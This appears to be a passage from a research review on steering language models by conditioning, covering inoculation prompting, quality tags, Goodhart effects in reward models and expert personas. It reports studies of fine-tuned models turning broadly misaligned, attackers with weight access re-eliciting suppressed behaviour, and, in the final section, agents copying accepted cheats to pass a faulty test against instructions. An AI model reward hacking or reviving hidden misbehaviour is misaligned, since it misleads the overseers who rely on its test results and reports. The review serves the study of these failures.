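Unlike in conditional pretraining, every training example in the simplest form of inoculation includes the instruction. The method relies on the model falling back on its earlier behaviour when the instruction is absent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean examples without the instruction. These follow neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behaviour or direct negations of the instruction.

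Prompts can still bring out the bad habit in all these versions. Tan and colleagues found that "You write insecure code", a prompt they had not used in training, could still bring out broad misalignment. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested the version with clean examples on models of around 30 billion parameters. Where the test was informative, the original instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned.

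As a remedy, Africa and Holmes replace the instruction with an invented token and delete the token before release, so that no user can type it. Typing the English instruction then produced at most 8% misaligned answers. For one model fine-tuned on reckless sports advice, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%. The method failed for flattery and harassment. In two of the three models, much of the bad behaviour also came back when an attacker with access to the weights searched for a prompt to trigger it. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

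Plain wording can also replace an invented token. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a base model of 120 billion parameters on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode identified by an invented token. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice, with prompts that described the model as being in this mode. Without such a prompt, it gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning alone. Its rate of other misaligned behaviour was 17%, compared with 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which uses plain wording instead of the token, did better on harmful advice and about equally well on the rest.

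When the researchers used ordinary English instead of the token to put the model in "quarantine mode", the rates rose to 51% and 37%. Before the fine-tuning, the same prompt had produced almost no misaligned answers. Adding more documents about the special mode did not reliably help. With six times as many, the rate of harmful advice rose from 26% to 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns the described misbehaviour more easily than it learns that the misbehaviour belongs to only one mode.

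According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite work that found the technique only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning.

### How much of the safety guarantee is left

A quality tag that covers most text is the mildest request considered so far. If 95% of texts have the "good" tag, asking for it can make any harm at most about 1.05 times as common (1/0.95). The imitator's own errors hardly grow either, whereas a request for the best hundredth can magnify them a hundredfold. The model also has plenty of examples of "good" text. If the scorer recognises a harm, asking for the tag makes that harm rarer, as it did with toxicity. Scorers' mistakes need separate treatment. Asking for text from one website's address is a much narrower request.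 If the site provides one text in 1,000, a harm can become up to 1,000 times as common.

Tags on single sentences can also add up to a narrow request. Korbak and colleagues blocked the "bad" tag before every line of code, so each line was a new request for "good". If the chance of a "good" tag is always 95%, the factor is at most 2.8 over 20 lines, but 169 over 100 lines. It stays much lower if bad lines cluster in a few files. If a good line has a 99.9% chance of being followed by another, the factor for 100 lines is about 1.2. The "good" tag may also be less common than its name suggests. For toxicity, a sentence apparently needed a probability of being toxic of no more than 0.056% to get the tag, and many harmless sentences might score higher.

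A more serious objection is that the model can still produce the text it learned as bad. Suppose 1% of texts contain some harm, and all of them are among the 5% tagged "bad". A plain imitator produces the harm 1% of the time, but a tagged model given the "bad" tag produces it 20% of the time. Developers can prevent users from typing the tag, but the inoculation experiments show that ordinary words can have a similar effect. Filtering the data instead of tagging it would not create this way to elicit the harm.

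In defense of tagging, Korbak and colleagues argue that filtering out all undesirable text severely limits a model's abilities, and that less varied data can make it less robust. The results of Maini and colleagues support the point about robustness. Africa and Holmes add that the prompts that defeated their method were highly irregular or openly asked for bad advice, so an ordinary filter on users' prompts should catch them. These are good reasons to prefer tagging in a product whose developer controls the prompts, but they are less convincing for a model that anyone can download, since its users can remove any filter and type any tag.

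Post-training may also weaken the connection between a tag and the behaviour it stands for. Maini and colleagues included some tagged examples in instruction training so that their model would keep interpreting the tag correctly. Their results do not show that a tag survives post-training without such examples. Tice and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, though only indirectly. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, their model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But that post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

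Korbak's thesis defends conditioning more broadly, as a safeguard against badly specified rewards. Human text contains much implicit information about what people want, so staying close to it could keep a system understandable and stop it from acting in ways unthinkable for humans. Korbak also sees alignment as a continual process in which methods applied after pretraining add to the evidence about human preferences that tags provide, so a tag does not have to make a model safe on its own. The argument from human text is strongest when the tag is common, because the model then stays closest to what people write.

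But a common tag does little to help a model exceed its demonstrators. Conditioning on a tag C can multiply the average of any nonnegative quantity, including a quality score, by at most 1/P(C). Suppose the quality of texts is spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that plain imitation averages 50. If "good" covers the best 95%, asking for it raises the average to only 52.5. A scale of 20 equally common tags would let the user ask for the best 5%, which average 97.5, but a harm that the score doesn't measure could then be up to 20 times as common as under plain imitation.

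## When the label is an imperfect measure of quality

Labels on a scale of 20 quality levels are only as accurate as the scorer that assigns them. The runs with the highest labels include the best ones, but also some that the scorer overrated. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. In machine learning, Goodhart's law usually means that a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want, stops tracking that quality when someone selects hard for high values of the proxy. How much damage this does under conditioning depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes.

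### Ordinary errors

Suppose that a label is the sum of a run's true quality and an error, that the two are independent, and that each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. What is the expected quality of a run with a label of 4? Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the total, and the answer is 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both averages are zero, it is

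expected quality = label × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) ).

About one run in 430 has a label of at least 4, and the average quality of these runs is 2.2. Selecting the same share of runs by true quality would give an average of 3.1. Label errors therefore reduce the improvement by about 30%, but a higher label still means higher expected quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because we can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much to discount a high label. But discounting only corrects our expectations and does not recover the lost quality.

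### Errors with a heavy tail

Normally distributed errors have a light tail, which means errors become rarer at least exponentially fast as they get larger. Heavy-tailed errors become rarer more slowly, so an enormous error is not much less likely than a large one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when someone conditions on a label of at least t and keeps raising t. Their Theorem 5 shows that the expected quality eventually falls back to the demonstrators' average if:

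- quality and error are independent, and average quality is finite;
- the error is "subexponential", so that when two independent errors have a very large sum, it is almost always because one of them is very large;
- very high quality is much rarer than a very large error. For some p > 1, tᵖ · P(quality > t) / P(error > t) tends to zero.

Under these conditions, a huge label is much more likely to come from a huge error than from very high quality, so it gives almost no information about quality.

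The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones that follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. True quality is standard normal in both columns.

| Label | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

The decline begins before requests become absurdly rare. With heavy-tailed errors, 4.5% of runs have a label of at least 3, and their average quality is about 0.9. About one run in 900 has a label of at least 10, and those runs average only 0.3. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds more generally that label and goal are negatively correlated among the top labels if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

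Kwa and colleagues also prove that expected quality grows without limit as the requested label rises, provided that quality has no upper limit and the error's tail thins out so fast that P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) tends to zero. The proof again assumes that quality and error are independent, and the result can fail if they are not. In their counterexample, the labels of unusually good and unusually bad runs are exact, while runs within one unit of the average have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet very high labels almost always belong to near-average runs with a large error, so expected quality again falls back to the average.

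### Demonstrators who game the label

Errors also depend on the run when some demonstrators aim at the label instead of the work. Suppose that 1% of couriers mark parcels as delivered before delivering them. The labels of honest couriers have a mean of 0, those of the gamers have a mean of 3, and both are normal with a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a run with label L is gamed are

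(0.01 / 0.99) × exp(3L − 4.5).

Each extra point on the label multiplies these odds by e³, or about 20. The values in the last column of the table hold if honest labels are accurate and gamed runs have an average quality of 0.

| Label L | Gamed runs, label exactly L | Gamed runs, label L or more | Share of all runs, label L or more | Expected quality, label exactly L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 27% | 3.1% | 1.9 |
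| 3 | 48% | 79% | 0.63% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 95% | 98% | 0.16% | 0.2 |

These results all fall within the bound P(B)/P(C). For a label of at least 2, the bound limits the share of gamed runs to 0.01/0.031, or 32%, which is not far above the actual 27%. For a label of at least 3, the bound excludes nothing, because gamed runs make up 1% of the total and only 0.63% of runs have a label that high.

When most runs at a high label come from gamers, quality is ruined, but the danger depends on what else gamers do. If they harm customers no more often than other couriers, the rate of harm is the same at every label. Suppose instead that they cause some harm, such as theft, in 10% of their runs, compared with 0.1% for honest couriers. The rate across all runs is then 0.2%, which may look acceptable, but at a label of 4 it is 9.5%, because nearly every run comes from a gamer. Such a difference is plausible,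 since a courier willing to falsify records may well be more willing to steal. A firm that wants to ask for high labels should therefore study the gamers' behaviour, because it can learn very little about that from the overall rate of harm.

### Which Goodhart effects apply to conditioning

Manheim and Garrabrant treat selection as a threshold, where a regulator allows only states that score at least some amount, which is the same as conditioning on a high label. They show that selection alone can cause two effects. The regressional effect comes from ordinary noise. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a range where label and quality are related differently. Their example is a gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was built for. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example for text. If longer answers were always better in the scorer's training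 data, the scorer may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with a different goal, like the couriers who falsify records. In one model by Manheim and Garrabrant, an agent who knows how the regulator scores arranges for what it wants to occur together with something that raises the score. This has no effect until the regulator selects for high scores, and then the regulator unwittingly selects for the agent's goal too. The same can happen with an imitator that has no goal of its own, because the people in its data may already have had one.

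Causal Goodhart, the remaining kind they describe, doesn't arise from selecting existing runs, because it requires an intervention in the world, such as building so many windmills that they slow the wind.

### Evidence from reward models

The best measurements come from reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use these models' scores as a proxy for human judgement. Measuring the damage directly would require many human judgements, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and checked those answers with the large model.

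The true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the formula

true score = d (α − βd), where d = √KL,

with the KL divergence measured from the original model, and with α and β depending on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting point when d is twice as large, which means four times the divergence. If the peak is at 2 nats, for example, the whole improvement is gone at 8. The formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance.

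With independent normal errors the true score would have kept rising, so something else must be going on. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart. Heavy-tailed errors are another candidate. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two publicly available reward models, scoring tens of thousands of random texts and, for one of the models, 16,000 texts by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. They think the likelier explanation is that errors and quality are not independent, although they could not rule out that the models in the 2022 experiments had heavier tails. (Cohen and colleagues offer a further reason for bad, high-scoring behaviour at a moderate divergence: a cautious imitator gives it some probability in new situations.)

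The loss can be large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. On school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with all 512 answers. On competition mathematics it fell from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 17.3% to 1.7%. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall of best-of-n is at least about 0.17 × √n times the typical scoring error.

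A scorer can undermine selection even if it is rarely wrong. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the labels accurate except at the top, where a higher label meant a worse answer. Even when only the top 5% were affected, a softer form of selection beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from around 50 draws onwards. With such labels, the scores would be misleading for half of the top tenth of answers and all of the top hundredth.

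### How far more labelled data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how hard one can select with a given amount of labelled data. In their model, the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The reward model learns from M comparisons, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any given question. For a policy with a KL divergence of K from the original, they prove that

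improvement in true quality ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first term inside the minimum limits what selection can achieve, and the second limits what the data can support. The second limit rises very slowly with more data. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and smaller ones of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies, selecting from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true score reached with each amount of data M grew roughly like √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. But ln M fitted that proxy almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

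Conditioning on C gives a divergence of ln(1/P(C)), so the result also applies to requests. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the upper limit stops rising once the request is for the best 1 in 6,000. But the improvement that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee, using a specially designed set of comparisons, stops growing at about the best 1 in 8. Between these two points, the theory doesn't establish whether a more ambitious request is worthwhile.

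### Is asking milder than maximising?

One can object that most of these experiments select the highest score available, whereas conditioning only requires a good one. *Embedded Agency* supports this intuition, observing that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimising too hard produces outputs outside the typical range.

The objection is right for moderate requests. Suppose a firm has a million courier runs, 10,000 of which have gamed labels. The run with the highest label is almost certainly gamed, since the best gamed label is probably near 7 and the best honest one near 5. If the firm asks for a label of at least 1, which a sixth of the runs have, only 6% of the results are gamed. But if it asks for at least 4, 98% are gamed, and conditioning is hardly better than maximising.

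There is less direct evidence about models that take a requested score as an input. Gao and colleagues suggest testing decision transformers in the same way, by comparing the requested score with the true score achieved. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) provides related evidence from a diffusion model, a type of model that generates images or plans by removing noise step by step. The model planned the movements of a simulated hopping robot. The reward achieved rose with the requested reward at first, but fell when the request exceeded 320, out of a theoretical maximum of 400. Here the score itself was the goal, so the decline shows the model failing outside its data rather than a bad label. When the label is only a proxy for the goal, both problems can reduce the true quality of the result.

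*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) analyses a diffusion model conditioned on a learned reward. The total error comes partly from learning the reward and partly from the diffusion model. The main diffusion error grows in proportion to the requested reward while the data cover that reward well, and with its square beyond that range. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise concludes that the right target depends heavily on what the data cover.

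### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to cap the label requested. Among the couriers, asking for a label of at least 2 gives 27% gamed runs and an average quality of 1.7, while asking for almost exactly 2 gives 4% and 1.9. Capping the labels themselves, so that everything above 2 counts as 2, does not help, because the top label then includes all the gamers with higher scores. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case, in which scores can grow forever. But it can also hide real differences. For example, if a share-trading program's rewards are clipped, all losses beyond the limit get the same reward, however large they are.

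Another defence is to use several labels. Suppose customers also rate the couriers, both labels agree on honest runs, and gamers can influence only the original one. If the firm asks for at least 3 on both, the share of gamed runs falls from 79% to 0.5%. If gamers learn to raise both labels together, the share returns to 79%. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies the idea to reward models, but models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some of their mistakes.

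Yu and colleagues penalise unusual answers instead. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When it predicts poorly, the answer is probably unusual, so they lower its score. With 512 answers per question, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on school mathematics, from 8.5% to 10.1% on competition mathematics and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the reasoning tasks. On the competition mathematics and reasoning tasks, selecting by typicality alone and ignoring the reward model raised accuracy further, to 11.9% and 22.1%. They had trained the second network only on school mathematics, so its success on the other tasks is encouraging. This penalty will also reject some answers that are unusual because they are excellent, and it cannot catch a trick that is common in the data.

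The most direct defence is to check samples at each level with a more reliable measure before asking for a higher level. Khalaf and colleagues do this for best-of-n and similar methods. They collect true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a stronger but more expensive model, and calculate where further selection stops helping. They also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average either moves in one direction or turns only once as selection gets stricter. The theorem is too strong as stated, because it also requires quality to change direction at most once as the score rises. If high scores are often gamed but the very highest are genuine, average quality can rise, fall and rise again as selection gets stricter, and their method could settle on the wrong turning point.

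Checking works well for common problems. At a label of 2, where 4% of runs are gamed, a sample of about 70 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one gamed run. At a label of 3, five runs are enough. Rare harms are harder to find, because ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless runs at each label value. The records may not contain that many, since only about 16 of 10,000 recorded runs have a label of at least 4. The imitator can generate more, but someone then has to judge them all, and the same tricks that inflate the label may fool the judge. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human judgements, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

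## Expert prompts and the quality of the context

A user can also ask for good work without any score or tag, by describing the author as an expert or by giving the model some good work to continue. Both methods rely on earlier text being evidence about who is writing. A good predictor continues a text the way its probable author would, whether that author is brilliant or incompetent.

### What three functions reveal about a programmer

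Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model can infer properties of a text's likely author, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferences influence how the model continues the text. In the ideal case, the inference follows Bayes' theorem.

Suppose that half of the programs in the training data come from careful programmers, who make a mistake in 10% of their functions, and half from careless ones, who make a mistake in 50%. With nothing to go on, an ideal imitator writes a faulty function 30% of the time. If it continues a file that starts with three correct functions, the probability that the author is careful is

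0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 0.85.

The next function is then faulty with probability 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 16%. If the first three functions are all faulty, the author is almost certainly careless, so the probability rises to about 50%.

A longer record of good work helps less and less. After ten correct functions the error rate is 10.1%, and it cannot fall below the careful programmers' rate of 10%.

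Prompts have a safety drawback that scores and tags don't. With a prompt, C means that the text begins with exactly these words, and any particular hundred words are so improbable that the bound P(B)/P(C) exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Conditioning still multiplies the rate of harm by P(C | B)/P(C), which may well be close to 1, because harmful and harmless authors could have used most of the same wording. But estimating this factor requires knowing which authors write such openings and how they behave.

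### Buggy code and weak chess

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports an early test with Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on code from GitHub. The researchers wrote subtly faulty solutions to 30 programming problems, with mistakes such as counting one step too many. They then gave Codex new problems, preceded by three correct solutions, three faulty ones or none. Across 158 problems, it wrote worse code after faulty solutions than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Its code with no examples was also significantly worse than its code after correct solutions. The two-author calculation predicts this order, with the best code after correct solutions and the worst after faulty ones.

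A comment telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little, possibly because the comment is weaker evidence about the author than the bugs are. In the calculation, three faulty functions make a careless author 125 times as probable as a careful one. If careful programmers are three times as likely as careless ones to write such a comment, the odds that the author is careless are still about 42 to 1.

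Codex might instead have done worse after the faulty examples because they were unfamiliar. The researchers think this was not a large factor, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of mistakes. The gap was also wider for larger models, which fits the idea that the model infers an author, because a better predictor should be better at recognising a careless author.

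Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for such an inference inside a 50-million-parameter network trained to predict the text of 16 million Lichess games. The text included the moves but not the players' ratings. From the network's internal activity, a simple classifier could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

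Karvonen then averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding the difference, a "skill vector", to the network's activity should make it predict stronger players' moves. The table shows how often the network beat the weakest version of Stockfish in 5,000 games:

| Start of the game | Network unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
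|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

A game that opens with random moves looks like a game between very weak players, so a good predictor should give weak moves a higher probability. Karvonen offers this as one possible explanation for the drop to 16.7%. The skill vector recovered about half of the loss without further training, so the network could play much better than it did. The rest of the loss may be due to the strange positions or the crudeness of the vector. The vector helped little in games with a normal start, perhaps because the players in the training data were already stronger on average than the network.

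### Do expert personas help?

The obvious way to use this effect is to give the model a role, or persona, for example by telling it "You are a lawyer". *ExpertPrompting* (2023) automates this by having a language model describe an expert suited to each request, then answer as that expert.

According to *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), the original study reported that the expert's answer was better 48.5% of the time, so the other 51.5% were ties or losses. The replication instead measured accuracy on reasoning problems and found an average gain of 1%. The paper reports this gain as significant, but the p-value is 0.21, so it could easily be due to chance.

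*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) also lists role-play prompting, by Kong and colleagues, and in-context impersonation, by Salewski and colleagues, among the positive results. In one role-play prompt, the model answers a question about coin flips as the coin. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers of this kind and found that 15 had tested only OpenAI's models. Some, including the impersonation study, had no comparison without a persona, so they can show that one persona works better than another but not that using a persona helps.

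Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) did make this comparison in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They tried 162 personas on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, using open models from four families. No persona did significantly better than using no persona, and some did worse. Personas from the question's field did slightly better than others.

Choosing the best persona separately for each question raised accuracy considerably, but none of the methods tested could reliably identify that persona in advance. With 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question, some persona will often get the right answer by luck, so the gain from choosing afterwards is not evidence of hidden expertise.

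Personas do change what models write. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) found that the answers of seven models varied more across 162 personas than across 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". But it is difficult to make that variation useful.

The 2025 study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues is somewhat more favourable to expert personas. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, an expert persona improved results or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B with moderately specialised experts, which improved results on 37% of tasks and worsened none. With very specialised experts, one Gemma model got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

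Irrelevant details in the prompt could matter more than expertise. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour reduced accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. That figure comes from the most harmful of several names or colours, so it overstates the typical effect. Still, such sensitivity is hard to explain as a sensible inference about the author's skill.

### When the default is already an expert

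Post-training probably explains much of the disappointment. A base model with no context predicts a typical author, but developers train an assistant to give good answers by default, so the persona has less to add.

Suppose that careful programmers are three times as likely as careless ones to introduce themselves as experts. For a base model that starts with equal odds of a careful or careless author, this introduction reduces the error rate from 30% to 20%. If post-training has already raised the probability of a careful author to 95%, the same introduction reduces the error rate only from 12% to 10.7%.

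Both Zheng and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and colleagues used only post-trained models, so their results fit this explanation but don't show that personas work better on base models.

Hu and colleagues propose a further distinction between the knowledge a model acquires in pretraining and the habits it acquires in post-training. On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. On an open-ended test, personas raised scores for extracting information and for science, where format matters, but lowered them for coding and mathematics.

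Hu and colleagues also tested models that developers had trained further on the output of R1, a reasoning model. Every persona, whatever its profession, improved these models' reasoning, coding and science answers. They attribute this to the extra context, which resembles the long texts in the models' later training. If they are right, an expert persona can improve a model's answers for reasons other than its expertise.

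Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested more recent models. They took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and removed the role from one copy of each task. They also added checkable instructions to both copies, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Another language model rated the depth of the answers, and a program checked the instructions. The table shows how the persona changed the results, in percentage points of each scale:

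| Model | Expert depth | Following the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

In one example, the task was to write a program to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" to the prompt changed a generic plan into one that warned against giving too much fluid to patients with brain injuries. The rating for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

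The judge was the Qwen model in the first row, and the four Qwen models in the study had the largest gains. Judges from three other companies agreed that personas increased depth but disagreed with the Qwen judge about whether personas made answers more correct. Ji and colleagues also cite *Playing Pretend*, a 2025 report by Basil and colleagues, whose subtitle states that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. The positive and negative studies are less contradictory than they look, because personas can make answers more thorough and more like a professional's without making more of them correct.

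The fall in obedience to instructions may have a similar cause. It was largest for instructions about the content of the answer and smaller for those about its format. Experts seldom avoid commas, so a model that writes more like them may be less likely to follow an unusual rule such as a ban on commas. This explanation is a guess, but the fall itself does not depend on the judge or on the length of the answers.

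### Claims that are too good to be true

Calling the author an expert sometimes helps, but calling the author a genius can backfire. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an online essay about language models, explains that a description improves the answers only if characters with that description tend to give correct answers in the training data. Text that describes someone as having an IQ of 9000 is probably fiction, and fictional geniuses often make stupid mistakes when the plot requires it.

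Suppose that 80% of the relevant texts are factual and 20% are fiction. In factual texts, ordinary people answer correctly 80% of the time and experts 95%. Fictional characters manage 60%, however clever they are supposed to be. The word "expert" is equally common in both kinds of text, but an IQ of 9000 is 100 times as common in fiction. An ideal predictor then gives these results:

| Description of the author | Probability that the text is factual | Correct answers |
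|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 76% |
| an expert | 80% | 88% |
| a genius with an IQ of 9000 | 4% | 61% |

Insisting that the story is true doesn't solve the problem, because the assurance is part of the same text and a novel can contain it too.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, another online essay, argues that conditioning ranks outcomes by how likely they are, not how good. For example, a request for a lot of paperclips produces someone who buys them from a shop. Similarly, if a prompt describes a character who knows the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen to be extremely hard to factor, the most likely character mistakenly believes they know them. Such a character may have poor judgement in other matters too.

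Flattering prompts may be less effective on better models, because what a model infers from a surprising statement depends on what other information it has. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a person who leaves the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about this person might infer that they are returning to the family home. If the model has the information that the person grew up in the area, it might infer an earthquake instead. Similarly, a model with accurate information about how IQ tests work should treat fiction or flattery as a better explanation than genius for a score of 9000.

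None of this is experimental evidence. A post-trained model might also treat a claim of expertise as a clumsy instruction to try hard, in which case the claim would do little harm. The argument still favours showing good work over claiming to be good, because a careless programmer can easily type "I am an expert" but will write three correct functions in a row only one time in eight.

### What comes with the expert

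Prompting an imitator to write as an expert may make its advice better informed but worse for the client, because it imitates the profession's habits as well as its skills. Suppose that financial advisers on commission recommend an expensive fund in 50% of their texts, and everyone else does so in 5%. If 2% of all texts about savings come from advisers on commission, a plain imitator recommends the fund 5.9% of the time. If 40% of the texts by self-described financial advisers come from advisers on commission, prompting it to write as a financial adviser raises this to 23%.

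Another such habit is confidence. Ji and colleagues examined 321 answers in which the largest Qwen model, given a persona, had added specific but unsupported details. About a third of these were statistics, and a quarter were names of people or institutions. The details made the answers sound more authoritative. Personas increased such additions only slightly, mainly by making answers longer, but a reader may be less likely to check a figure that seems to come from a cardiologist.

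A persona can also improve a model's conduct. When Hu and colleagues told a model that it was a safety monitor, it refused 70.9% of attempts to get round its safeguards on one test, up from 53.2%. For models retrained on R1's output, the refusal rate stayed at zero with every persona. The researchers explain that the retraining had destroyed the earlier safety training, and that a persona can only amplify behaviour that survived the retraining.

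*The Waluigi Effect* is more pessimistic about prompting a model to play a good character. A rule in a text is evidence that someone breaks it, as when a forum bans a topic that its members keep raising. A character who seems polite may also be a rude one who is pretending. Since the pretender gives polite replies too, only a rude reply can tell the two apart, and it rules out the truly polite character. The essay therefore conjectures that the model will eventually behave badly in a long conversation.

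For an ideal imitator, this conclusion goes too far. Suppose that 10% of apparently polite characters are pretenders, and that each reply from a pretender has a 1% chance of being rude. After 100 polite replies, the chance that the character is a pretender falls to 3.9%, because a pretender would often have been rude by then. At most 10% of conversations ever turn rude, however long they last. The essay is right that a single bad reply can change everything after it. A real model can also make a rude reply by mistake and then continue as a rude character would, so more than 10% of its conversations could turn rude.

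### Cheating that spreads through the context

Recent experiments show that context can strongly affect the behavior of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. Vaid instructed them not to write code to fit the test and to report any task they could not complete. When agents running GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated.

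Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions. If the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated. If it showed only honest work, 4% did. In a further experiment with three models, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheat | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
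| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When the context included an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The same context can therefore affect post-trained models very differently.

The agents may have inferred that they were the kind of author who cheats, as Codex apparently inferred that the programmer was careless. But some of the results don't fit this well. If it were the whole explanation, agents should have copied a cheat most often when they believed it was their own, because their own past cheating would be the best evidence about their character. When Vaid presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

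Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both gives permission and shows a method that passes the test. A sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests had a similar effect. Of 68 lone agents who read that sentence and saw no cheat, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read it. If cheats also spread by showing a method, that would explain why rejected ones spread too. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

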